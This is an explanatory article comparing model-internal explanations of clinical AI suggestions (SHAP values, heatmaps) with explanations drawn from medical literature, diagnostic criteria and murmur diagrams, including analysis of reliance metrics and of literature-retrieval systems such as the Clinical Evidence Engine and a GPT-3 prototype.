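# Explaining Clinical AI in Medicine's Own Terms: Literature, Diagrams and Diagnostic Criteria Compared with Model-Internal Explanations

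## Two ways to explain a clinical AI suggestion, and how to tell which is better

A clinical decision support system is software that helps clinicians diagnose or treat patients, for instance by estimating stroke risk or flagging suspicious skin lesions. Many newer systems use machine learning models, which developers train on past cases to produce suggestions for new patients. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) describes most of the best-performing models as opaque, meaning that users cannot follow how the model gets from a patient's data to a suggestion. Explainable AI is the field that tries to show users how it does so, or to give them some other reason to accept or reject the suggestion.

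People may hesitate to act on an AI suggestion that comes without a reason. Hildt describes a randomised trial of a model that analysed emergency calls and alerted dispatchers to suspected cardiac arrests. The model was faster than the dispatchers and missed fewer cases, yet dispatchers who received its alerts did not identify significantly more cardiac arrests than those who worked alone. The alerts came without any explanation, which Hildt thinks could have made the dispatchers hesitate. Nobody has studied their reasons, however, and the model's many false alarms may also have put them off.

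Clinicians can get two kinds of explanation for an AI suggestion. A model-internal explanation describes how the model reached its output. A domain-specific explanation supports the output with material clinicians already use, such as literature, guidelines, diagrams or diagnostic criteria.

### One suggestion, explained twice

A hypothetical 76-year-old woman has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. An AI tool estimates her five-year stroke risk at 24% and suggests replacing her aspirin with an anticoagulant, a drug that makes blood less likely to clot. Her physician wants to know why the tool suggests this change.

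In one version of the tool, the physician sees a bar chart. It starts with the model's average prediction across all patients, 10%, then adds 9 percentage points for this patient's earlier stroke and 5 for her age, giving 24%. In another version, the physician sees a summary of a randomised trial, also invented. The trial enrolled 3,000 people over 70 with atrial fibrillation and gave half of them the anticoagulant and half aspirin. Each year, 2 in 100 people on the anticoagulant had a stroke, compared with 4 in 100 on aspirin. Serious bleeding was about equally common in both groups.

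The bar chart is a feature attribution, which scores how much each input contributed to the output. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, a widely used method that gives each input a score for a single prediction. The idea comes from game theory. *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) describes the inputs as players and the difference between this prediction and the average one as a payout, which the method divides among them.

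To see how SHAP divides a prediction among the inputs, suppose the model would predict 14% from the woman's age alone, 18% from the earlier stroke alone and 24% from both. If SHAP starts from the average of 10% and adds age first, age contributes 4 points and the stroke contributes 10. If it adds the stroke first, the stroke contributes 8 points and age contributes 6. SHAP averages over the possible orders, which gives 5 points for age and 9 for the stroke. A model with ten inputs has more than three million orders, so the software usually estimates the average. The result describes only the model's arithmetic. *To explain or not to explain?* warns that clinicians may mistake such associations for causes.

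For images, the usual feature attribution is a heatmap (or saliency map), an overlay marking the parts of the image that most influenced the output. A common method, Grad-CAM, starts from a late layer of the network, which represents the image as a set of coarse grids, each with high values where some learned pattern appears. It calculates how strongly the score for the predicted disease depends on each grid, weights the grids accordingly, adds them up and stretches the result over the original image, with the most influential areas shown in red.

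The coarse grids produce coarse heatmaps. In *PulmoX-Net*, a paper on a chest X-ray classifier, clinicians reviewed 100 of these heatmaps and judged that 93 lay wholly or partly on the lungs and chest, while 9 showed attention to artefacts. The model had classified all 100 X-rays correctly, so the review doesn't show how the heatmaps look when the model is wrong. Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* describes a larger comparison, covering seven heatmap methods and ten conditions. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* reports that the heatmaps consistently did worse than radiologists at locating disease. A heatmap can be misplaced either because the method misrepresented what the model used or because the model did use the wrong part of the image.

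Two other kinds of explanation recur in the medical experiments. A concept-based explanation names the clinical features the model found, such as an irregular border on a mole. An example-based explanation shows similar, contrasting or altered cases. For the woman with atrial fibrillation, an altered case, which researchers call a counterfactual, could be a copy of her record without the earlier stroke, for which the tool would no longer suggest the anticoagulant. Most of the cardiovascular clinicians interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* found SHAP good for a quick overview and wanted counterfactuals available when a prediction seemed doubtful.

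### Vocabulary and origin

An explanation can be both clinical and model-internal. It is clinical if it uses the terms clinicians use with each other, and model-internal if it comes from the calculation that produced the suggestion.

| Explanation | Terms | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | Regions of an image | The model |
| SHAP values | The model's inputs, which may be pixels or laboratory results | The model |
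| Diagnostic criteria | Named signs, such as an irregular border | The model, if it detects the signs and uses them; otherwise a separate program |
| Murmur diagram | The sketch of heart sounds that physicians learn in training | Possibly the model |
| Trial report or guideline passage | Clinical evidence | Documents outside the model |
| Reason written by a language model | Medical prose | Generated text that need not match the calculation |

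A murmur diagram is domain-specific, and it can also be model-internal if the model computes the shape of the murmur in reaching the diagnosis. A citation is usually only domain-specific. Hildt discusses a mixed design, a tool for diagnosing attention deficit hyperactivity disorder in adults, in which one component represents medical knowledge explicitly and gives explanations in terms of that knowledge.

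Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what determined the model's output. Justification is whether the reason given supports the suggestion. In the invented case, the trial may completely justify the anticoagulant, but it is not a faithful explanation because the model never used it. The bar chart may be perfectly faithful but justify nothing if the model has learned to give weight to something irrelevant. Plausibility is a third property, which *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines as being convincing, regardless of whether the model was right or the explanation is faithful.

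### The argument for clinical reasons

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam are among the best-known critics of model-internal explanations in medicine. They argue, as reported in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025), that such explanations can be useful for studying a model in general but not for deciding about one patient. In their view, the clinician often cannot tell whether the explanation of a single case makes sense, and falls back on unsupported intuition.

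*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* gives the example of a heatmap that marks the lower left of a suspected melanoma. The dermatologist looks there, finds a suspicious feature and assumes that the model used it. But the map shows only which area influenced the model's output, and the same area may contain a ruler or a surgeon's pen mark that happened to accompany melanomas in the training images. The paper calls this missing step the interpretability gap, which dermatologists fill with what they already believe. Babic and colleagues, quoted in Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, call the result "ersatz understanding".

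Cinà and colleagues accept the criticism for images but dispute it for patient records. A pixel has no meaning by itself, so nobody can know whether the model "saw" the kidney that the radiologist sees. But a clinician who learns that body mass index and blood glucose drove a prediction can ask whether that is sensible, because those values mean something on their own. This reply seems right, and it narrows the criticism considerably, since the bar chart for the woman with atrial fibrillation avoids much of what is wrong with the melanoma heatmap. The criticism also does not prove that a trial report would help more, which needs a separate argument.

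Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the person verify the advice, and that an account of the model's reasoning rarely does so. Their main example is an AI tool that reports that a maze has a way out. If the tool gives only this verdict, the user must either trust it or solve the maze. If it also draws the path, the user can trace it quickly, accept the verdict where the path is open, and work only on the mazes where the path runs into a wall. The person and AI together can then outperform either alone, even when the AI is the weaker of the two. Researchers call this complementary performance.

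Fok and Weld tested the idea against 29 published results. They judged that 24 of the explanations did not allow verification. Of these, 21 showed no complementary performance, and in the other three, advice with a confidence score had achieved it without any explanation. Complementary performance occurred with all five explanations that allowed verification. The split is clear, but Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves, and the results were already public. The five successes came from mazes, trivia and other question-answering tasks. The only result on patient care, from a study of sepsis treatment that used feature weights, was among the failures.

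Fok and Weld count a factual question as verifiable if the tool shows a passage from a trusted source that contains the answer. A trial report is close to that, since the physician can read whether the trial enrolled people like her patient and how they fared. *To explain or not to explain?* reports a related argument that clinicians care more about using information from trustworthy sources than about fully understanding how a system produced it.

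The check is only partial. Fok and Weld imagine a harder maze with three exits, where the question is which exit is nearest. They expect that a path to one exit would not help, because the user would need to see the shortest path to each of the three. The invented trial has the same gap, because it compares the anticoagulant only with aspirin and a third drug might be better. It also gives rates for a group, and no document can settle whether this particular woman will have a stroke. On Fok and Weld's account, a trial report or a guideline should help where it makes the suggestion easier to check, but a reason in familiar clinical terms that the clinician cannot check should do no better than a heatmap.

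### How a good reason can hide a faulty model

Now suppose the woman never had a stroke. Her father had one, and the software that read her record entered it as hers. The bar chart shows the error, because its longest bar is for a stroke she never had. Her physician couldn't detect the error from the trial report, and would have good reason to find the report convincing, since the trial is sound and she is the right age for it. But the risk estimate behind the suggestion is still far too high, and the same software will misread the next record too.

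*Artificial intelligence in digital pathology* notes that a heatmap centred on a tissue fold or a scanner artefact can alert a pathologist that an image model has learned a spurious correlation. Fok and Weld agree that this can happen with glaring errors, such as a lung cancer model that relies on a mark outside the lung, but they doubt that it happens often enough to improve everyday decisions. A model can be wrong for a reason that looks credible, and a clinician may reject a correct answer because the model reached it for a bad reason. For a single decision, Fok and Weld rank verifiability above faithfulness. They reserve faithful explanations for other work, including debugging and audit.

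That division of labour is reasonable as long as somebody does the audit. Cinà and colleagues want individual clinicians to take part, because clinicians who see why a model made its predictions can notice and report failures that validation missed. Clinicians cannot spot those failures from literature alone.

*A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) points out that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may deceive users about how a model behaves. Language models produce such explanations easily. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites studies in which people found a model's explanation of its own answer persuasive even though the answer was wrong. In an August 2026 study in *Nature Medicine*, described by DHInsights, primary care physicians and lay people judged images of skin lesions with an AI prediction alone, with a written explanation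 from a language model or with example images. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that the written explanations raised confidence even when the model was wrong, and that clinicians did best with the prediction alone.

*Artificial intelligence-assisted endoscopic diagnosis of esophageal squamous cell carcinoma* cautions that heatmaps, too, can look convincing without being faithful to the model. The arguments on both sides therefore don't settle which kind of explanation is better. That is an empirical question, and the answer depends on what an experiment measures.

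### Preference, trust, accuracy and reliance

Preference is what clinicians say they would rather have. Trust is an attitude towards the system, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. Accuracy is the share of final decisions that are right. Appropriate reliance means accepting AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and automation bias is the tendency to do so.

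A study that measures one of these outcomes may provide little evidence about the others. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) asked 63 surgeons and physicians to make decisions about blood products before surgery. Each saw an AI result in one of three forms: alone, with SHAP values, or with SHAP values and a clinical explanation. Acceptance was highest when the clinical explanation was included. This is direct evidence that clinical reasons influence clinicians, but greater acceptance is only an improvement when the advice is right.

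Preference for an explanation may also depend on its format. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024) tested two feature-attribution methods on medical students and members of the public, and found that format often mattered more than content and that people tended to prefer text. SHAP values normally appear as a chart and clinical reasons as prose, so a clinician who prefers the clinical reason may simply prefer text to charts.

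Trust in an AI system is an imperfect measure of whether people follow its advice. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank client who distrusts an adviser but still concludes that the advice is the best option available. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's stated reliance on an AI system accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they agreed with its advice. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies and concluded that explanations can raise clinicians' trust, including their trust in wrong recommendations.

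To measure reliance properly, Schemmer and colleagues ask each participant for an answer before the AI advice appears and for another one afterwards. Without the first answer, nobody can tell whether a person followed the advice or already agreed with it. They then discard the cases where the first answer and the advice coincide, and compute two fractions from the rest:

- RAIR (relative AI reliance) = decisions where the person was first wrong, the AI was right and the person switched to the AI's answer ÷ all decisions where the person was first wrong and the AI was right.
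- RSR (relative self-reliance) = decisions where the person was first right, the AI was wrong and the person kept the right answer ÷ all decisions where the person was first right and the AI was wrong.

Both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better for both.

### An example with 100 decisions

In an example with invented numbers, physicians make 100 decisions like the one about the anticoagulant, each with two possible answers. Their first answers are right in 60 cases, and the AI is right in 80. They go through the cases twice, starting from the same first answers, once with the AI's advice alone and once with a trial report beside it.

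| First answer | AI advice | Decisions | Right in the end, bare advice | Right in the end, with trial report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 12 | 24 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 70 | 78 |

The trial reports raise accuracy from 70% to 78%, so anyone judging by accuracy alone would recommend them. RAIR doubles from 12/30 (40%) to 24/30 (80%), but RSR halves from 8/10 (80%) to 4/10 (40%). Physicians abandon a right answer to follow the AI twice with the bare advice and six times with the reports. Accuracy still rises because the AI is usually right, so physicians have three times as many chances to gain from following it as to lose.

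Suppose the same physicians use the same tool in a second hospital, with unfamiliar patients, where the AI is right in only 50 of 100 cases. The physicians' first answers are still right in 60 cases, and the AI agrees with 35 of these and contradicts 25. It could correct 15 of their 40 wrong answers. If RAIR and RSR stay the same, the physicians finally get 61 cases right with the advice alone and 57 with the reports, so the explanation that helped in the first hospital does harm here.

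Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) report a similar combination of effects in real physicians in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. The physicians' average accuracy rose, but they gave up right answers more readily when a citation seemed to support wrong advice.

Model-internal explanations do not change the two fractions in a consistent direction. Schemmer and colleagues asked 199 people to spot fake hotel reviews, with or without highlighted words that had influenced the AI. The highlights raised RAIR from 30% to 39%, at the edge of statistical significance, while RSR barely changed (72% and 69%). Trust was about the same in both groups, so a trust questionnaire would not have revealed the effect. In *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)*, an experiment with 126 people who classified images, explanations shown beside confidence scores instead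 raised self-reliance and lowered AI reliance. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that written explanations raised appropriate reliance overall by 2 to 4 percentage points, but participants overrode wrong advice about as often with them (38%) as without (40%).

Experiments that measure RSR ask people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's suggestion, so they may understate over-reliance in clinics where the suggestion is on the screen from the start. HospiMedica reports that users relied more on the AI when they saw explanations before forming their own view.

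Fok and Weld object to grading reliance by outcome. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time, an unsure person does well to follow the AI, even on the rare occasion when it is wrong. They would rather assess whether people defer to whichever party they should expect to do better and, above all, how accurate the team is. The objection is fair with respect to blame, because a low RSR does not show that clinicians were careless. But in each case that lowers RSR, a clinician still gave up a correct answer about a patient.

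## Medical literature shown beside an AI suggestion

In the anticoagulant example, someone had already found a suitable trial and summarised it. A working tool has to do both for any patient, in the few minutes a clinician can spare. Qian Yang, an information scientist at Cornell University, and her colleagues built two early systems to do this. In 2021 they showed that software could match detailed clinical questions to trial reports. In 2023 they placed literature beside AI suggestions and interviewed clinicians about it.

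*Clinical Evidence Engine* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) described the earlier system and gave three reasons why explaining the model was not enough. First, clinicians often found such explanations slow to understand and too complicated. Second, some distrusted a prediction even when they fully understood how the model had produced it, because medicine ranks evidence by type of study and that ranking does not include model predictions. Randomised trials and systematic reviews, for example, rank above single observations. Third, researchers tend to design each explanation for one model and one decision, but a clinician may soon have to assess a blood-test model, an X-ray model and a disease-course model for the same patient. A literature search can work the same way for all three because it needs the patient's details and the model's suggestion, but not access to the model.

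### PICO and the catheter question

Doctors and nurses learn to search the literature with a scheme called PICO, which stands for population, intervention, comparison and outcome. The main example in *Clinical Evidence Engine* concerns arterial catheters, thin tubes that intensive care staff place in an artery. The clinician wants to know which of two antiseptics carries the lower risk of infection. PICO divides the question into four parts:

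| Element | The catheter question |
|---|---|
| Population | Adults in intensive care who need an arterial catheter |
| Intervention | Povidone iodine-alcohol |
| Comparison | Chlorhexidine-alcohol |
| Outcome | Catheter infection |

The scheme also covers diagnosis, where the clinician compares two tests, and prognosis, where she asks whether a condition raises the risk of an outcome, though some questions have no comparison.

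PICO makes questions precise, but search engines at the time handled precise questions poorly. PubMed, the main search engine for medical research, returned nothing when Hou and colleagues entered the whole catheter question. Trialstreamer, a system that automatically extracts PICO elements from trial reports, could define a population only by a single condition, such as diabetes, and not also by age or medical history. Clinicians could rephrase the question, but earlier research suggests they have only two or three minutes to search during patient care.

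### How the Clinical Evidence Engine worked

The system used Clinical BioBERT, a language model that other researchers had trained on biomedical and clinical documents. Models of this type turn text into numbers rather than writing answers, and a simple classifier can use those numbers to sort or label the text. Hou and colleagues fine-tuned the model, meaning they trained it further on examples of the task.

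Their examples came from a public collection of 4,991 clinical trial abstracts on cardiovascular disease, cancer and autism. Medical experts and paid online workers had marked the words in each abstract that described the population, interventions and outcomes. The collection contained no search queries, so Hou and colleagues made them by joining the marked phrases. Some queries contained every PICO element and others only a few, because real questions are often incomplete. Each abstract supplied four matching pairs of query and abstract and four mismatched pairs.

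If the collection contained a trial of the two antiseptics, the marked phrases from its abstract would form a query about adults in intensive care, arterial catheters, povidone iodine-alcohol, chlorhexidine-alcohol and infection. That query would be paired with its own abstract as a match and with an unrelated abstract, such as one about autism, as a mismatch. The model learned from thousands of such pairs to estimate the probability that a query and an abstract belong together.

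A clinician types the catheter question as an ordinary sentence. The software joins the sentence to each abstract, and the model calculates the probability that the two match. The software then lists the most probable matches first. A separate classifier labels each word of an abstract as population, intervention or comparison, outcome, or none of these. The software groups neighbouring words with the same label into phrases and removes duplicates. The clinician can then check whether the trial enrolled adults in intensive care and compared the right antiseptics without reading the whole abstract.

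Hou and colleagues reported which trials the system returned for a question about a man with locally advanced prostate cancer, though not for the catheter question. The man's doctors had chosen drugs that suppress male hormones and wondered whether adding radiotherapy would help him live longer. The top result was the final report of a randomised trial of that combination. The extracted phrases gave the stages of cancer in the trial, the two treatments and the outcomes, including overall survival, deaths from prostate cancer and bowel side effects.

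Hou and colleagues say these phrases can concisely answer the doctors' question, but none of the phrases they list shows which group lived longer. "Overall survival" is only the name of what the trial measured. The system found the right trial and helped the doctors judge whether it fitted their patient, but they would still have to read the result themselves.

### Why 99.44% flatters the system

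Hou and colleagues trained the retrieval model on 4,000 abstracts and tested it on the other 991, which gave 7,928 test pairs. They repeated this five times with different divisions of the collection. On average the model classified 99.44% of the pairs correctly. The best version of keyword matching, which accepted an abstract if it contained 40% of the query's keywords, reached 95.35%. The counts from one run show where the two methods differed:

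| Method | Matching pairs accepted | Mismatched pairs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical Evidence Engine | 3,943 of 3,964 | 3,940 of 3,964 |
| Keyword matching | 3,654 of 3,964 | 3,905 of 3,964 |

The test was easy because Hou and colleagues built its queries from the annotations in the abstracts, so a query about a trial used the trial's own words. A real clinician might type "arterial line" where the report has "arterial catheter", or "skin prep" for the antiseptic. The high score for keyword matching is a warning sign, since the system was built because keyword search was weak. Hou and colleagues defend their queries by arguing that clinicians learn to phrase questions in PICO form, which is a fair defence of the queries' structure but not their wording. Even the prostate cancer question shares most of its key terms with the title of the trial that ranked first.

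The test also differed from a real search in that half of its pairs were matches, whereas nearly every abstract in a medical database is irrelevant to any given question. In the run shown above, the model wrongly accepted 24 of 3,964 mismatched pairs, or 0.6%. At that rate, it would accept about 30 wrong abstracts along with the right one in a search through all 4,991, and about 6,000 in a search through a million. A few of these might be useful, because the test counted every abstract except the source of the query as irrelevant, even if it reported a similar trial.

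A clinician with 30 candidates and three minutes will read only the first few, so the order of the list matters more than the accuracy of each yes-or-no judgment. Hou and colleagues did not test the order because, they explain, no dataset had correct rankings to compare against.

The score for extracting PICO elements is much lower and probably more realistic. The researchers compared the system's labels with human annotations on 200 further abstracts. Of the words the system labelled, about 70% were correct (its precision), and it found about 76% of the words that it should have labelled (its recall). The F1 score combines the two into one number that is high only if both are high:

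F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.70 × 0.76 ÷ (0.70 + 0.76) = 0.73

Hou and colleagues report 0.74 in their text and 0.73 in their results table, compared with 0.68 for the best earlier system. A clinician who relied on the extracted phrases alone could still miss an age limit or an excluded condition that made the trial irrelevant to her patient.

### A relevant trial that does not support the diagnosis

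Hou and colleagues also describe an imagined case in which the literature accompanies another AI tool's prediction. A nurse practitioner in a small rural hospital is assessing a 15-month-old girl for autism. The standard tests indicate autism, but the nurse practitioner doubts the diagnosis because the girl is securely attached to her parents. An AI tool analyses a three-minute video of the girl with her family and estimates a 54% probability of autism. The tool combines eight complex models, so the nurse practitioner cannot easily tell whether to trust the estimate.

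The Clinical Evidence Engine composes a query from the girl's medical record and the features that the AI tool extracted from the video. The query includes her disruptive behaviour, her secure attachment and autism. The top result is a randomised trial of a programme that trains the parents of autistic children. The system extracts from the trial's abstract a statement that autistic children's attachment behaviour is strikingly similar to that of other children. Hou and colleagues conclude that this confirms the diagnosis.

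The passage does not confirm the AI tool's suggestion of autism. If autistic children and other children attach to their parents in similar ways, secure attachment is not evidence for or against autism. Every child in the trial already had the diagnosis, so the trial could not show how to tell autistic children from others. The nurse practitioner can stop counting secure attachment against the diagnosis, but the AI tool's estimate remains barely better than a coin toss. If she reads the passage as confirmation, she will be more confident than the evidence allows.

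The query made this more likely because it contained the suggested diagnosis, so the search favoured studies of children who had that diagnosis. A second search that left out autism, or named another possible cause of the girl's behaviour, could have returned studies of the alternatives. The case is fictional, so it can't show how often real clinicians would make this mistake, and Hou and colleagues report no test of the system with clinicians. But the case shows that a trial can be sound, recent and about the right kind of patient without bearing on whether the AI's suggestion is correct.

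### How doctors check each other's advice

Hou and colleagues noted that hardly anyone had studied how clinicians use literature in practice. Yang, Hao and colleagues (2023) began with that question in *Harnessing Biomedical Literature to Calibrate Clinicians' Trust in AI Decision Support Systems*, presented at CHI, the main human-computer interaction conference. They aimed to find out how clinicians validate each other's suggestions and then design an AI tool that fits the same habits.

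The researchers interviewed nine doctors from a range of specialties and three clinical librarians, who help hospital staff find research. According to Newswise's *AI tool gains doctors' trust by giving advice like a colleague*, a press release from Cornell, doctors who disagree about what to do look for relevant studies and case reports, then consider how good each study is and how closely it applies to the patient.

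Two doctors who disagreed about the antiseptic, for instance, might find a large randomised trial in adults with arterial catheters and a small study of children with a different kind of catheter. The trial would normally settle the disagreement, because it is better evidence and its patients are more like theirs. If the only large trial had been in children, they would have to decide how far its result applies to adults.

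PICO identifies who took part in a trial and what the researchers compared, which helps readers judge whether the trial applies to their patient but not whether it was done well. The Clinical Evidence Engine searched only trial reports, which is a rough quality filter, but it did not distinguish careful trials from poor ones. Hou and colleagues left levels of evidence, the ranking of studies by type, to future work.

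### The GPT-3 prototype

For the 2023 prototype, Yang and colleagues used GPT-3, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, to find and summarise relevant research. One side of the screen showed the patient's details, medical history and laboratory results. The other side showed the AI's diagnosis or treatment suggestion, followed by relevant studies, each with a short summary. In an interview for Healio's *Q&A* (2023), Yang said the team made versions for neurology, psychiatry and palliative care.

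The clinicians found the evidence easy to understand and said they preferred it to an explanation of the AI's inner workings. Yang gives two reasons why literature should serve them better. The first is that doctors routinely read and critically examine trial results, whereas learning how AI works is not their main job. The second is that every AI system makes some errors, so doctors have to recognise which patients the AI is wrong about. A general understanding of the algorithm or its training data is little help with that, and Yang thinks even an AI expert with plenty of time would find it very hard.

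The point about familiarity is convincing, but the point about individual errors is weaker. A trial report can expose an error when the suggestion contradicts the trial or when the patient differs from its participants, but not when the tool has misread the patient's record, as with the father's stroke.

The prototype also did not show whether the AI tool had been validated in clinical trials, which is rare for such tools. Newswise reports that many of the doctors wanted to know this. The studies on the prototype's screen were about the disease or the treatment. A trial may show that a drug works without showing that the software chooses the right patients for it, and a doctor who sees the trial beside the suggestion may mistake it for evidence that the software works.

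Clinicians in emergency care have little time to digest literature and told the researchers they would want one succinct summary of all the evidence. Yang called this tricky, because the summary must not leave out critical nuances. *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction* (2025), a survey of clinicians, found that respondents in intensive care and surgery similarly favoured explanations that present the key information quickly. The survey also supports the basic idea of the prototype. Respondents liked free-text explanations, but their answers led its researchers to recommend adding evidence, such as similar patients or retrieved literature.

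Yang told Healio that the tool could be especially useful in hospitals with few resources. Some large research hospitals employ full-time librarians to look up evidence for physicians, and software could give smaller hospitals some of the same help. Literature could also guide decisions when there are too few patient records to train a predictive model. Yang and colleagues list this among the opportunities their study revealed, along with the need to keep clinicians from losing their skills.

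### Preference without a measure of reliance

The prototype's stated aim was to convince clinicians to accept correct suggestions and reject wrong ones. But Yang and colleagues describe their method as qualitative, and their summary reports only that the approach was promising and raised new design questions. Neither their abstract nor the press release says how often clinicians accepted right or wrong suggestions, so RAIR and RSR can't be calculated from them. When Healio asked Yang whether physicians could weigh recommendations better with the system, she answered "I think so!" and gave the two reasons above, but no measurement.

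The comparison with model-internal explanations also rests on interviews. Clinicians said which kind of explanation they preferred, but neither the press release nor the interview mentions a trial of both kinds on the same cases. The team that built the prototype conducted the interviews, so the clinicians may have softened their criticism out of politeness. Their preference still matters because clinicians may ignore a tool whose explanations they dislike.

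Many studies of clinical AI rely on what people report about themselves. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that 57 explicitly measured trust, 41 of them through self-reports such as survey questions. A review by Jackson and colleagues found that clinicians often could not reliably tell correct AI recommendations from incorrect ones, and that their decisions became substantially worse when the AI was wrong. A clinician may honestly report that the literature helped her judge the AI's advice when it mainly made her comfortable with the advice.

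It matters a great deal whether the tool shows evidence against its own suggestion, and Yang and colleagues intended it to. They write in their abstract that GPT-3 uses literature to show a suggestion's robustness and applicability "or the lack thereof". The press release and the Healio interview, by contrast, refer to research that supports the AI's decision. The published summaries do not report how often contrary studies appeared on screen or what clinicians did when they saw one.

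The choice between a balanced search and a search for supporting evidence would matter a great deal in practice. If an AI tool suggested povidone iodine-alcohol and the best trial favoured chlorhexidine-alcohol, a balanced search would show the clinician that trial, and she could then reject the suggestion. A search for support might find a smaller, older study in which povidone iodine-alcohol did well. The clinician would see a real study, accurately summarised, and would have less reason to object than if the tool had shown her no literature. The 2023 study predates the experiments that measured how physicians respond to citations backing wrong advice.

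### What newer language models changed

Both systems now use outdated technology. Clinical BioBERT needed 32,000 labelled pairs of queries and abstracts to learn one task, and GPT-3 is several generations old. Current language models can perform many of the same tasks from written instructions alone. *Zero shot interpretable biomedical literature appraisal* tested how well two later OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, could judge the methods of randomised trials from written instructions, using a sample of 800 articles, and compared them with a fine-tuned model of the older type. Judging methods is the part of the doctors' routine that the Clinical Evidence Engine left out.

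For each question, the Clinical Evidence Engine had to run its model once on every abstract in the collection, which is manageable for 4,991 abstracts but slow for millions. Newer tools mostly use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a fast search fetches a few documents and a language model writes an answer from them, usually with citations. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Evidence Search and Synthesis* describes clinicians using language models at each step, from formulating the question to synthesizing the evidence.

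Researchers can now test such systems on more realistic questions. In *Evaluating a large language model's ability to answer clinicians' requests for evidence*, librarians gave a chat tool based on GPT-4 real requests that medical librarians had already answered, then compared its answers with the medical librarians' syntheses. The wording of real requests does not come from the abstract that answers them, so this kind of test avoids the main weakness of the 99.44% score.

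The most visible change for clinicians is that a language model can state a trial's result. The man with prostate cancer and his doctors would learn whether radiotherapy lengthened survival, whereas the older system gave them only the name of the outcome. But the older system copied its phrases word for word from the abstract, where a doctor could find them. It might mislabel or miss a phrase, but it could not invent one. A language model can write a fluent sentence that the trial report does not support. *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination* calls such statements hallucinations and warns that they may influence decisions because they sound plausible. A doctor who wants to use a generated summary to check an AI suggestion therefore has to check the summary first, which takes up some of the two or three minutes the tool was meant to save.

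## Murmur diagrams for diagnoses from heart sounds

A trial report comes from outside the model, so it can't show how the model reached its suggestion. Brian Lim, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, and his colleagues tried to make the clinical reason part of the model's calculation. *Diagrammatization and Abduction to Improve AI Interpretability With Domain-Aligned Explanations* (Lim, Cahaly and colleagues, 2025) introduced DiagramNet, which diagnoses heart valve disease from sound recordings and explains each diagnosis with a murmur diagram.

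### What a murmur is and how clinicians draw it

A heartbeat makes two main sounds, often written "lub-dub". The first, S1, comes from the valves that close when the heart starts to contract. The second, S2, comes from the valves that close when the contraction ends. The heart pumps blood out between S1 and S2, a phase called systole, and refills between S2 and the next S1, a phase called diastole.

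A murmur is an extra heart sound, usually a whoosh or a rumble, caused by turbulent blood flow. Valve disease causes murmurs mainly by narrowing a valve (stenosis), which forces blood through a small opening, or by preventing it from closing properly, which lets blood leak backwards (regurgitation).

Clinicians listen for when the murmur occurs and how its loudness changes. To draw it, they mark S1 and S2 as vertical bars along a line that represents time, and sketch the murmur between them as a shape whose height is its loudness. Four common valve conditions have different textbook shapes:

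| Condition | What is wrong | Phase | Loudness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aortic stenosis | The valve out of the heart's main pumping chamber is too narrow | Systole | Rises, then falls, like a diamond |
| Mitral regurgitation | The valve into that chamber leaks | Systole | Roughly level from S1 to S2 |
| Mitral valve prolapse | The same valve bulges backwards and may start to leak partway through the contraction | Systole | A click, then a murmur that lasts until S2 |
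| Mitral stenosis | The same valve is too narrow | Diastole | A snap soon after S2, then a rumble that fades and often grows again before S1 |

The shapes follow from the way blood flows. In aortic stenosis, the flow through the narrow valve builds up as the heart contracts and then tapers off, and the murmur gets louder and softer with it. In mitral regurgitation, the pressure in the pumping chamber stays far above the pressure behind the leaking valve throughout systole, so the leak and its sound are fairly steady. A diamond shape is therefore a reason to suspect aortic stenosis that a physician can explain, but it isn't proof. Real murmurs vary, and physicians normally confirm the diagnosis with an ultrasound scan of the heart.

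A good heatmap of a heart recording would highlight systole for both aortic stenosis and mitral regurgitation, because both murmurs occur then. The physician would still have to work out what the model had found there, which is the same interpretability gap that dermatologists face when a heatmap highlights the corner of a mole. A murmur diagram closes this gap by showing the feature that distinguishes the two diagnoses.

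### Reasoning from a sound to its cause

DiagramNet uses abductive reasoning, a term from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Abduction starts from an observation and looks for a hypothesis that would explain it. For example, a physician who hears a murmur that rises and falls between S1 and S2 has reason to suspect a narrowed aortic valve, because one would produce that sound. She can then use deduction to test each suspicion, working out what she should hear if it is true and comparing that with the actual sound.

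Later philosophers used the name "inference to the best explanation" for the procedure of listing hypotheses, comparing how well they explain the evidence and accepting the best one. The conclusion may be false even if every observation is correct. For example, a murmur that rises and falls can also occur when thickened heart muscle obstructs blood flow just below the aortic valve.

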